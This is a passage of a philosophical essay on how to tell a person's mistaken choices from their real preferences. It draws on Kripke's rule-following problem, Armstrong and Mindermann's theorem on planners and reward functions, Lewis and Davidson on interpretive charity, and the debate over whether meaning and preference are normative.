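But Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which focused on the rule about mixing lotteries and its reverse. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 per cent of the time. The rate was the same for the ordinary rule and the reversed one, even though the reversed rule makes no sense. Under the proposal, the choices people abandoned to fit the reversed rule were mistakes. It seems more likely that many of these people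 were confused and that their revisions were the mistakes.

The same experiment included a reasoning test with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the ordinary rule (36 against 17 per cent of conflicts). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 against 30 per cent). This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who think more carefully about a conflict will change their choices to fit the rule.

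The order of the arguments could also matter. In the German experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of the people who read it, and Allais's persuaded 38 per cent. If we assume, for simplicity, that people who read both would respond to each at the same rates, and that nobody abandons a view after reading an argument for it, then of 100 people who start by breaking the principle, about 67 would still break it after reading Savage's argument first, but only 47 after reading it last. Whether the original choices of about 20 people count as mistakes would therefore depend on the order.

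### Kripke's objection one level up

Smith forgets to carry, so she answers 19 + 19 with 28 and gets 28 again when she checks her work. If a teacher lays out two rows of 19 beads and asks her to count them, she will get 38 and withdraw her answer. Someone who meant the function without carrying would presumably stand by 28 after counting the beads. The proposal therefore correctly classes Smith's answer as a mistake, which checking by her usual method failed to reveal.

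Kripke's sceptic can question the withdrawal just as he questioned the answer. Smith is disposed to say 28, and to change it to 38 when she sees the beads, but he can ask why the second disposition should settle what she means. Perhaps she means the function without carrying, and the beads have confused her. Some of her revisions clearly go wrong. Suppose she correctly answers 68 + 57 with 125, then changes it to 135 because a confident classmate persuades her that she left out a ten. Under the proposal, 125 is her mistake. We want to say that the teacher corrected her and the classmate misled her, but if our only reason is that the beads lead to the sum, we have assumed that she means addition.

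The same thing happens with choices. The shopper swaps regular coffee for decaf because of a label, then swaps it back because a salesman tells her that decaf is for timid people. If we count only revisions that bring her closer to what she wants, we are defining her preference in terms of itself.

We could ask whether the chooser would later withdraw her revision. Smith would probably give up 135 after counting beads, and the shopper might be annoyed with the salesman by the time she got home. But this second revision could also be a mistake, and so could a third. Each further revision adds another disposition, and the sceptic can ask why that one counts.

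### Whether stable agreement would help

A natural place to stop is where the person no longer changes her mind. We could say she prefers an option if she would keep choosing it no matter how often she reviewed the choice or how much she noticed.

Agreement between levels can be strong evidence. Suppose each of three reviews has an 80 per cent chance of identifying which of two tins the shopper prefers, and we start with even odds. If the reviews go wrong independently and all favour decaf, the odds that she prefers it are 64 to 1. If all three depend on the same dim bulb and go wrong together, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as after one review. Similarly, the courier who always looks two stretches ahead could agree with herself every time she reviewed her route, because each review would have the same limit. To get independent checks, a designer would have to vary the light, the day,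 the presentation and the person asking. But these calculations assume that the shopper already has a preference, so they can't explain what that preference consists in.

A bolder view defines preference as stable agreement. This stops the regress, since there is no further fact for a stable verdict to be wrong about. But if the courier never looked further ahead under any review, she would prefer the river road by definition, and her slow rides would not be mistakes. We could add a review in which someone shows her the whole journey, but then we'd have to decide which reviews to include, and the salesman's visit is a review too. A person might also reach different stable verdicts through different reviews, as the readers of Savage and Allais might.

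Sometimes the chooser keeps changing her mind about which choice was a mistake. Every evening the smoker decides that smoking that day was a mistake and resolves to quit, and every morning, when the craving returns, she decides that resolving to quit was the mistake. Perhaps she has no settled preference between smoking and stopping. A machine that does her shopping would still have to choose between ordering cigarettes and nicotine patches.

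## Simplicity and charity as constraints on interpretation

To work out what the smoker wants, a friend would consider both her smoking and her resolutions, and look for an account of her beliefs, desires and weaknesses that makes good sense of everything she does. Some philosophers think that a person's preferences are nothing more than those included in the best overall interpretation of her, and that a choice is a mistake if it goes against them.

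Many absurd interpretations fit what a person does, so the view needs a further account of what makes one interpretation better than another. One way to exclude the absurd ones is to prefer simple interpretations. Another is to prefer charitable interpretations, which treat the person as largely rational.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits a person's behaviour under some planner, so behaviour alone rules out very little. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also warn about machines that act for a person whose reward function is unknown. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible, and the person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

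The planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof looks contrived, so a preference for simplicity might exclude it. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They consider three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour. The table applies these pairs to the shopper's 200 trips, 100 in each light, with each trip counted as a separate situation.

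| Planner | Reward function | Mistakes in 200 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she did, whatever she wants | 0 for everything | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she took, 0 for the other tin | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she took, 0 for the other tin | 200 |

For comparison, she makes 85 mistakes if she always wants decaf and 25 if her taste changes with the light.

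None of these three contrived pairs is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits the shopper's behaviour. A short program can generate that behaviour by running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function, and another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs. If the simplest pair takes n bits, each of the three therefore takes at most n + c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

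Every pair also has a reversed version, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of what the reward function favours. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and takes only a few more instructions to describe. So the account in which the shopper always wants decaf is about as simple as one in which she always wants regular and makes 115 mistakes. Negative values of β create the same ambiguity for the Boltzmann rule.

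These proofs depend on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true account of the shopper and every other account takes millions of symbols. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above have short programs. They argue convincingly that ordinary languages qualify, since finding the highest reward, for example, takes little more than a loop, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

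Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones, and they support this with informal arguments. One concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of this bias for each product. But much of that detail affects the person's behaviour, so any account has to include it. They argue that calling some of it bias takes further information, because people disagree about what is irrational, and the same person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

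Suppose the contrived pairs take 1,020 bits and the true account takes 1,200. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an account for each extra bit, so each contrived pair would start out 2¹⁸⁰ times as probable as the true account. If the conjecture is wrong and the true account also takes 1,020 bits, it is still only as probable as each contrived pair and its own reversal. The proofs are therefore enough to show that simplicity can't identify what someone wants, and if the conjecture is also true, simplicity strongly favors a wrong answer.

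Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that much the same results hold when complexity includes the time a program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three contrived pairs, but someone could get around this requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

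### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer might learn more by intervening than by only watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated user who repeatedly picks one of several options and has to learn how often each succeeds. The observer sees only the picks and must decide whether the user perceives the results accurately.

In the simplest kind of bias, the user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ then seems to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). If u is 0.5 and v is 0, two options that succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time seem to succeed 40 and 30 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those lower rates will produce the same pattern of picks, so no record of picks, however long, can distinguish the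 two users. The better option still looks better, so this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which option is better for the user. It would matter if v were larger than u, because the worse option would then look better.

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which a user who expects an option to succeed tends to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on an inferior option forever. But the observer can expose the bias by making the chosen option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user soon gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely when the observer could force the user's choices, and 27 when the user chose freely.

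This test works for biases that depend on what the user already believes, but it can fail for the simpler bias that distorts every result in the same way. When v is zero, both users see every forced failure as a failure, so the test reveals nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when v is above zero. They did not test human subjects, and they acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would drive real users away.

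Intervention doesn't avoid the theorem about planners and rewards either, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation an experimenter could create. Biechy and colleagues get further because they compare only two types of user and assume that both want successes. Without that assumption, a woman who returns to a restaurant after sixteen bad meals may have confirmation bias, or she may like the owner.

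Looking inside the person might provide evidence that her behaviour doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls in a game of poker. She may want Bob's money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. If we could read her decision procedure and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when this was above a half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would have to know that the quantity she computes represents her chance of winning, which brings back the question of what determines the content of a thought.

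### Natural things to mean and to want

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists simplicity among the replies to the sceptic that Kripke considers and rejects. On this proposal, you meant addition because it is a simpler function than quaddition. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a reply that avoids this objection in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Green, for example, is more natural than grue, which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Addition is likewise more natural than quaddition, and Lewis thought this made it more eligible to be what someone means. On his view, this eligibility is part of what makes it true that you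 meant addition, not just evidence that you did.

Lewis applied the same idea to desires. *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's defence of Lewis, repeats his example of a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is for a life lasting an even number of weeks. An interpreter shouldn't ascribe this desire to anyone if a more natural one fits equally well. Presumably, an interpreter also shouldn't say that the shopper has a basic desire for decaf in good light and regular in dim light.

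Naturalness improves on a simplicity prior in two ways. If it is objective, its ranking of interpretations does not depend on the choice of programming language. It also applies directly to what the person wants, rather than to the combined length of a planner and a reward function. The greedy pair is easy to program once we have the shopper's behaviour, but wanting "whichever tin I took on each trip" is very unnatural.

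Favoring natural properties doesn't rule out every wrong interpretation, though. Wanting regular coffee and disliking decaf involves the same properties as wanting decaf and disliking regular, so the reversed account is just as natural as the original. Many real desires are also quite unnatural, such as a stamp collector's desire for only the stamps with a particular misprint from a particular year. One may also doubt that there is an objective ranking of properties by naturalness, or that people's desires follow it. On Lewis's view, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge, and hardly anyone wants those for their own sake.

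Lewis could reply that naturalness mainly breaks ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott stresses that naturalness was only one of Lewis's constraints and thinks commentators have given it too much attention. But the preference that changes with the light fits the shopper's purchases far better than the other preference does, so naturalness can't decide between the two until something else makes them tie.

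### Lewis and Davidson on charity

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but not what he thinks or what his words mean. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires. The interpretation is radical because it starts without any knowledge of Karl's mind.

Elliott sets out Lewis's two main principles. Under the principle of Rationalisation, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If he raises his arm, for example, we should ascribe to him beliefs and desires that made raising it a good idea. Under the principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would if we had lived his life. More exactly, the same way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to our beliefs and from his experience to his, and the same basic values should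 underlie both our desires and his. If no interpretation fully satisfies both principles, the best one balances them.

Rationalisation excludes two of the three contrived pairs. The indifferent pair gives the shopper no reason for anything she does, and the anti-greedy pair gives her a reason against all of it. But the greedy pair satisfies Rationalisation perfectly because, according to that pair, she always takes what she wants. Only Charity excludes it, since nobody we know wants whatever they happen to take.

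Taking beliefs into account also makes the two readings of the shopper equally charitable. In dim light the tins look alike, so she has no reason to think that the nearer one is regular, and she could reasonably take it whether she wanted decaf or regular. On either reading, the only choices that still look unreasonable are the five regular tins she took in good light. A principle that only breaks ties can then favour the more ordinary desire, which is for decaf throughout. Her 80 regular tins are still mistakes, because she preferred decaf, but they no longer count against her rationality. The man with his soup and salad can see what he is eating, so the same reasoning doesn't make his summer salads mistakes.

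The courier with stiff knees is easy to understand, since the physical facts include his knees and most people want to avoid pain. The other courier is harder, because she has an accurate map and still takes the slow river road. Rationalisation favours ascribing a desire that makes this sensible, such as a desire for two quick stretches at the start. Charity favours ascribing the desire to arrive sooner, which most of us would have in her place. Lewis tells us to balance the two principles, but this doesn't settle how much bad planning we should ascribe to her to avoid ascribing a strange desire.

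He also expected some cases to have no answer, and gave "the confused desires of the compulsive thief" as an example. The smoker may be another such case, because relief from a craving and good health are both ordinary things to want.

Donald Davidson used charity to interpret speech as well as action. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, explain his method. The interpreter first observes which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means. She then uses decision theory to work out which sentences the person believes. Finally, she assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible. If she didn't assume the person was mostly right, she could give the sentences almost any meaning and explain any odd results as false beliefs.

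Davidson thought that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable in this way. Lewis, as Elliott reads him, thought that beliefs and desires are physical states inside people, and that principles like Rationalisation describe what those states typically do across people in general. One person's state can therefore count as a desire for fame because of what it does in others, even if it seldom has that effect in her. This allows an individual to be wrong most of the time. It helps less with a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the state's typical effects would then include the mistake.

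### The Boltzmann rule as a measure of charity

The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is a weak, quantitative principle of charity. It gives higher probability to interpretations on which a person makes fewer and smaller mistakes. Suppose that β times the utility gap between the two tins is always 1. Each purchase that an interpretation counts as a mistake instead of a correct choice lowers the probability of the record by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The record is therefore e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as probable if the shopper made 25 mistakes as it is if she made 85.

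β determines how charitable the learner is. If β is zero, every interpretation fits equally well, including the contrived ones. As β grows, the learner needs more evidence from other choices before it counts a choice as a mistake.

The principle is weak because it covers only the link between utilities and choices. Like Rationalisation, it doesn't specify what a reasonable person would believe or desire, so the greedy pair also satisfies it. Designers add something closer to Charity when they choose the features of a reward function or give some utilities a higher prior probability. They rarely describe this as charity, but a designer who leaves the light out of the shopper's reward function has in effect decided that it would be unreasonable to want regular coffee only in the dark.

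In another respect, the rule is stricter than ordinary charity. We readily conclude that a friend usually makes the same mistake, but a learner using the rule can't conclude this about a choice between two options in a fixed situation. Lewis warned against interpretations that make people too rational, and Elliott emphasises that Lewis's standard was only "near-enough" rationality.

### Whether charity can select one interpretation

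Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that any principles of this sort can lead from physical facts to a single correct interpretation. They focus on representation theorems, results in decision theory that derive beliefs and utilities from preferences. Such a theorem guarantees that if someone's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. They argue that every existing theorem is inadequate for interpretation in at least one of three ways, which they call underdetermination, inapplicability and inaccessibility.

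Lewis and Davidson both relied on a theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In this theory, preferences fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility, so they leave each underdetermined. In the invented example below, Karla may get a pay rise and may have a sunny weekend. Utility measures how good the news of an outcome would be, with 0 for no news at all.

| | Probability, first reading | Utility, first reading | Probability, second reading | Utility, second reading |
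|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rise | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Sunny weekend | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The products are 0.4 and 0.1 on both readings, and we can extend the same conversion to everything else she cares about without changing any of her preferences. But on the first reading she thinks sunshine is more likely than a pay rise, and on the second she thinks it is less likely. Naturalness is no reason to prefer either reading, because both concern the same pay rise and the same weekend.

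Stronger conditions can remove this ambiguity, but they make the theorem inapplicable to real people. Leonard Savage's version requires that for every consequence there be an act that produces it in every possible circumstance. Karla would need preferences about an act that gives her a long and happy retirement even if a meteorite kills everyone next week.

Other theorems need information that physical facts about behaviour don't provide. James Joyce's version starts with facts about which things Karla believes more strongly than others. Richard Bradley's requires her preferences between conditionals, such as "if we have chicken, there will be white wine" and "if we have beef, there will be beer". We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice could reveal which conditional she would prefer to be true.

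Elliott replies that Lewis's theory never relied on these theorems. Lewis didn't think that preferences alone determine everything else, so Karla doesn't need to satisfy the strong conditions. Her evidence and what she would do if it were different also constrain her beliefs. If she would pack for the beach after a good forecast and look for a new flat after a hint from her manager, that helps show how likely she thinks each outcome is. These are facts about dispositions, so they are accessible in principle.

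Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we can't apply Charity without first knowing how Karla interprets her evidence and what she believed before. Elliott answers that an interpreter can instead look for the combination of evidence, beliefs, desires and options that fits together best, much as one solves a set of equations for several unknowns at once.

He also shows why choices are hard to interpret without evidence about beliefs. Karl is cycling and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He prefers changing lanes to carrying on, and carrying on to stopping. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. This doesn't show that he preferred stopping all along, because losing an option changed what he believed. A preference learner that removes options to test someone's ranking could misread them in the same way.

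Elliott seems right that the trilemma doesn't apply to Lewis's actual theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do establish that preferences and a representation theorem are not enough, but Lewis also relied on other constraints. It doesn't follow that these constraints select one interpretation. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched them and accepted indeterminacy in unusual cases.

The trilemma also skips a step that preference learning needs. It takes Karla's preferences as given and is about what she believes, and both readings in the table rank the pay rise first. The shopper's case involves the earlier step of inferring preferences from choices when some of the choices are mistakes.

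### Kasparov's win

Stuart Russell, one of the founders of inverse reinforcement learning, doubts that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem matters much in practice. Armstrong reports the exchange in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. Russell pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to believe that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake, though this was possible in principle.

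Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but people do sometimes try to lose a game and fail. Armstrong has sometimes done this at chess against his young daughter, when she didn't notice the chance he had left her. We can rule this out for Kasparov because he was playing in public for $700,000, and we know what such a match means to a champion. If Kasparov played his own daughter for the same sum in Monopoly money, we might interpret the same weak move as kindness.

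Russell and Armstrong can both be right. Russell's example shows that an interpreter with ordinary knowledge of people can dismiss many of the accounts that the theorem allows. Armstrong's shows that this knowledge doesn't come from the moves. The theorem matters more in practice in cases like the smoker's, where people with that knowledge still disagree.

Armstrong suggests that machines could get the missing knowledge from language models, which are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people want. He gave GPT-3, an early model, a prompt saying that Kasparov had made a weak queen move against Deep Blue, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The answer was yes. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, the answer was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her. Current models presumably do better. If so, a machine could use what Armstrong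 calls "normative assumptions" without a programmer having to write them down.

A reader who commented on the post got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful ones from the original version. The good judgement may therefore have come partly from people's ratings of answers, and those ratings are also choices that somebody had to interpret. Armstrong also mentions that a model may handle a phrase like "human flourishing" well in text without applying it to the world as we would.

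### Inferring values from other values

We can also use background knowledge to check whether a supposed preference fits the person's other preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we already know that he hates anchovies, we can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can.

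De Font-Reaulx extends this to things a person values as a means to something else. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. He calculates the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is

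V(vaccinated) = (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5

We can also reason in the other direction and infer from her vaccination that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function gives a number to each outcome but doesn't record that she wants the vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks this omission has led researchers to overestimate how hard it is to predict human values. We know that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if he has never seen one, because we know he values his health.

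This gives the interpreter a better basis for judging what the shopper wants than counting tins. If she avoids tea at night, complains about sleeping badly and believes that caffeine is the cause, then a preference for decaf fits her other behavior and beliefs, unlike a preference for regular coffee in dim light.

The inference itself relies on the charitable assumption that people want the means to what they want. Without it, we could reverse all of Miriam's values together and suppose that she wants flu but consistently chooses the worst ways to catch it. The method also does not rank the values at the end of the chain. The smoker's patches and cigarettes both fit other things she values, since the patches serve her wish for health and the cigarettes serve her wish for relief.

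### What charity requires

Charity requires a standard for when a person makes sense. In 1974 Lewis described the standard as what Karl *ought* to believe and desire, which suggests that an interpreter needs a true theory of rationality. But Elliott quotes a later letter in which Lewis writes that ordinary psychology draws a "(descriptive!) distinction between rational and irrational". On this view, the interpreter needs only a description of the standards people use to make sense of one another. Psychologists could discover those standards by experiment, much as Baker and colleagues did when they asked people where a moving dot was going.

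The descriptive version requires less of the interpreter, but people interpret differently. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that three people with different desires and beliefs would probably interpret Karla charitably in three different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Lewis could keep only the standards that nearly everyone shares and accept that the remaining cases have no answer. Those standards would probably still count the shopper's 80 regular tins as mistakes. They might leave the courier's 90 river trips undecided, if some people see a planning error in them and others see a woman who likes the river.

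A shared standard of rationality could also be wrong, if there are facts about what is rational. Many people violate Savage's sure-thing principle even after reading the argument for it, and their friends don't usually find them hard to understand. Those choices are probably not mistakes if charity needs only a description of how people interpret one another, but if it needs a true theory of rationality, we can't tell whether they are mistakes until we know whether Savage's principle is correct.

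## Whether calling a choice a mistake is a normative claim

If an interpreter needs a true theory of rationality to tell whether a choice was a mistake, the verdict depends partly on how people ought to choose. Writers on preferences and on meaning often call such verdicts "normative", but they use the word in at least three senses, only one of which concerns what people ought to do.

### What "normative" can mean

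Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if observation can't supply it. A learner needs such an assumption about a person's planner before it can infer her reward function. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise, with the person's reward function taking the place of what ought to be.

The comparison is right that a premise is missing, but a reward function describes what someone wants, which may have little to do with what ought to happen. Suppose two friends spend £30 on lunch. We can't work out what either meal cost from the total unless we learn something else, such as that one meal cost £12. That missing premise is an ordinary fact about a price, and it implies nothing about what anyone ought to eat or pay.

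Other writers call something normative when a standard sorts cases into correct and incorrect. Boghossian, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, gives the examples of playing music from a score and folding a folding bicycle. Nobody has to adopt such a standard, but once someone does, we can judge their performance by it. "By her own ranking she took the worse tin" is a judgement of this sort, because it only compares the tin the shopper took with one she ranks higher.

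Calling a choice a mistake doesn't prescribe anything. Suppose a burglar would rather have cash than jewellery. He takes a box that he thinks is full of banknotes, but it contains brooches. He made a mistake by his own ranking, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have taken the cash.

A claim is normative in the strongest sense if it is about what someone ought to do, has reason to do or would be rational to do. The burglar's ranking implies such a claim if we add that people always have some reason to do what they most prefer. Perhaps they do, and the burglar's reason is just weaker than the reasons against stealing. But that premise is separate from the ranking, and someone who rejects it can still agree that he took the wrong box.

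### Whether meaning implies an ought

Philosophers of language disagree about whether the meaning of a word is enough to imply that you ought to use it correctly, or whether that conclusion needs a separate premise. Kripke started the modern debate. On a dispositional theory, if you mean addition by "+", you *will* answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. Kripke objected that if you mean addition, you *should* answer 125, whatever you actually answer. He thought this objection would refute dispositional theories even if they could solve the problem of error.

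In 1989, Boghossian gave a modest reading of the normativity of meaning. He took it to be just the familiar fact that if "green" means *green*, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. A theory of meaning therefore has to identify something from which we can work out the correct uses of a word.

In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, Whiting defends the stronger claim that if "red" means *red*, a speaker may apply it to red things and ought not to apply it to anything else. Other reasons can outweigh this obligation. For example, you should call a blue object "red" if that is the only way to save your children's lives.

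The best argument for this view is that when we call Smith's answer of 28 incorrect, we seem to mean that something has gone wrong with it, not just that it belongs in a different category from correct answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), Whiting holds that misapplying a word violates an obligation, though not a serious one, even when neither the speaker nor the audience cares about the truth.

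The philosophers Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi accept that words have conditions of correct use, but deny that these conditions imply anything about what a speaker ought to do. Glüer and Wikforss point out that "correct" has both normative and non-normative uses, so a true statement may be correct only in the sense of being true. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* summarises Hattiangadi as arguing that the only plausible claims about what a speaker ought to say depend on the speaker's wish to tell the truth or to communicate.

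In *Is Meaning Normative?* (2005), Boghossian came to accept much of this. Suppose a woman means addition by "+", is asked for 68 + 57, and wants to mislead her listener. Given only what she means and what she wants, she should say something other than 125. She should say 125 if she wants to tell the truth, but any fact can produce an ought when combined with a desire. If it is raining and you want to stay dry, you should take an umbrella, but that doesn't make rain normative.

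This seems the stronger case. Whiting could say that the liar still violates a minor obligation, but Hattiangadi replies that a mere desire can't override a real obligation, even a minor one. If the woman's wish to mislead is enough to make 125 the wrong thing to say, her words never obliged her to say it.

Kripke's error objection holds whether or not calling an answer a mistake is a normative claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory that makes errors impossible is wrong regardless of whether anyone ought to avoid them. The theory has to count Smith's answer of 28 as incorrect even if she has no obligation to say 38. Similarly, if the shopper wants decaf, a learner that counts her 80 regular tins as correct choices has misdescribed her, even if nobody thinks she ought to buy decaf.

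In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian describes correctness as evaluative but not prescriptive. A false belief is defective even when misleading evidence meant the person ought to have formed it. He adds that a dispositional theory might explain this defect as a difference between how someone responds and how she would respond in ideal conditions. That explanation depends on whether anyone can specify those conditions.

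### Ginsborg's intermediate view

Hannah Ginsborg proposes a more basic kind of normativity, which involves more than a disposition but less than a full obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a word has a particular meaning for someone who is disposed both to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. The speaker can regard them as appropriate without knowing a rule or already understanding the word. A parrot that says "green" whenever it sees something green has only the first disposition.

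Suppose a speaker gets distracted and calls a lemon "green". She has failed to do both what she is disposed to do and what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make what she said a mistake. Critics object that this view makes correctness depend too much on the speaker's own attitude. Smith, for example, regards 28 as an appropriate answer to 19 + 19, so it is hard to see how Ginsborg's view could count that answer as wrong.

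Ginsborg was writing about words, but we can ask the same question about choices. A smoker who wishes to quit is disposed to smoke but not to regard smoking as appropriate, whereas a contented smoker is disposed to do both. We can describe this difference without saying what either of them ought to do, and it is a reason to treat only the first smoker's smoking as a mistake. But her attitude changes when her craving returns, so we would need a way to choose between the two attitudes. The view also fails to identify the first courier's mistakes, because she thinks the river road is a good route.

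### Oughts about beliefs and oughts about preferences

Boghossian gave up the idea that meaning alone implies an ought, but he made an exception for belief. He argues that belief by its nature aims at truth, so people ought to believe only what is true, regardless of what they want. They can't follow this norm directly. He compares it to the rule "buy low, sell high", which stock traders can follow only by using other rules, such as ones based on a company's accounts.

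He finds no similar norm for desires. Suppose Ebenezer wants Howard Dean to be the next president. His desire will be satisfied if Dean wins, but this doesn't make the desire correct or incorrect, and it doesn't imply that Ebenezer ought to want anything else. If he wants Dean to win just because he falsely believes that Dean will cut his taxes, only the belief is incorrect.

The shopper's purchases in dim light fit this pattern. She believes the tin is decaf, and by Boghossian's norm she ought not to believe this, because it is false. The norm applies to her belief, and no separate norm applies to her taste for decaf or to the purchase.

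Preferences differ from meanings in a way that might support the view that preferences are normative. A speaker may not want to tell the truth, but someone who prefers decaf always has the relevant want, because the preference is that want. The conditional "if you prefer decaf, you should take decaf" therefore always applies to her. But the "should" comes from a general principle about pursuing what one wants. Her preference only determines what that principle recommends, just as rain determines whether someone who wants to stay dry should take an umbrella.

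Papineau (1999) takes a similar view of judgement, arguing that truth is not normative in itself and that we ought to seek it only because we have moral or personal reasons to value it. Similarly, a designer may have moral reasons to build a machine that gives the shopper what she prefers. Those reasons explain why the machine should fetch decaf, but they don't make choosing the regular tin a mistake.

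### A woman who won't wait

Calling the shopper's choices mistakes may not require a normative claim, because we are fairly sure what she wants. Such a claim is harder to avoid when people disagree about which ranking is a person's own. In an invented example, Nadia's employer offers her a choice every month between one day off that month and two days off the next. She always takes the single day. She can't sell her days off, save them or borrow against them. Even when asked in January, she chooses one day in June over two in July, and she doesn't change her mind when June arrives. After twelve offers, she has had 12 days off instead of 24.

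| | Nadia is impatient | Nadia is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of one day off this month | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of two days off next month | 0.8 | 2 |
| How she chooses | Takes the option with the higher utility | Multiplies next month's utility by 0.4, then compares |
| Mistakes in twelve choices | 0 | 12 |

Both accounts predict all of Nadia's choices, while the first puts her discounting in the utilities and the second puts it in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention inconsistency over time as a bias, but Nadia is consistent. She is an impatient person who gets what she wants if the standard requires only consistency, but she makes the same mistake every month if it requires equal concern for every part of one's life.

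Her own corrections don't settle the matter either. In January she stands by her choice of the day in June. If someone asks her in July, after that day has passed, she will naturally wish she had two days off ahead of her. We could say that the January answer counts because it is about a choice she can still make, or that the July answer counts because impatience no longer distorts it. But each reason already favours one of the two accounts.

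We can apply either standard without prescribing anything. A person who thinks Nadia should do as she likes can agree that she makes twelve mistakes by the standard of equal concern, just as an atheist can say what a religion forbids. Somebody makes a normative claim when they say that she *really* prefers the two days *because* it is irrational to care less about next month.

More facts about Nadia wouldn't make this step unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a complete list of a speaker's dispositions doesn't determine which principle should take us from those dispositions to what she means. We would likewise need a principle to get from Nadia's dispositions to her preferences, and whether we describe her as impatient or biased depends on which principle we use.

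The principle could come from a standard of rationality, but even this may not be a claim about what people ought to do. Some philosophers argue that Davidson's principle of charity is non-normative because it only states what makes something a belief or a meaningful remark. On this reading, if rationality is part of what it is to have a preference, saying so doesn't prescribe anything, just as saying that squares have four sides doesn't.

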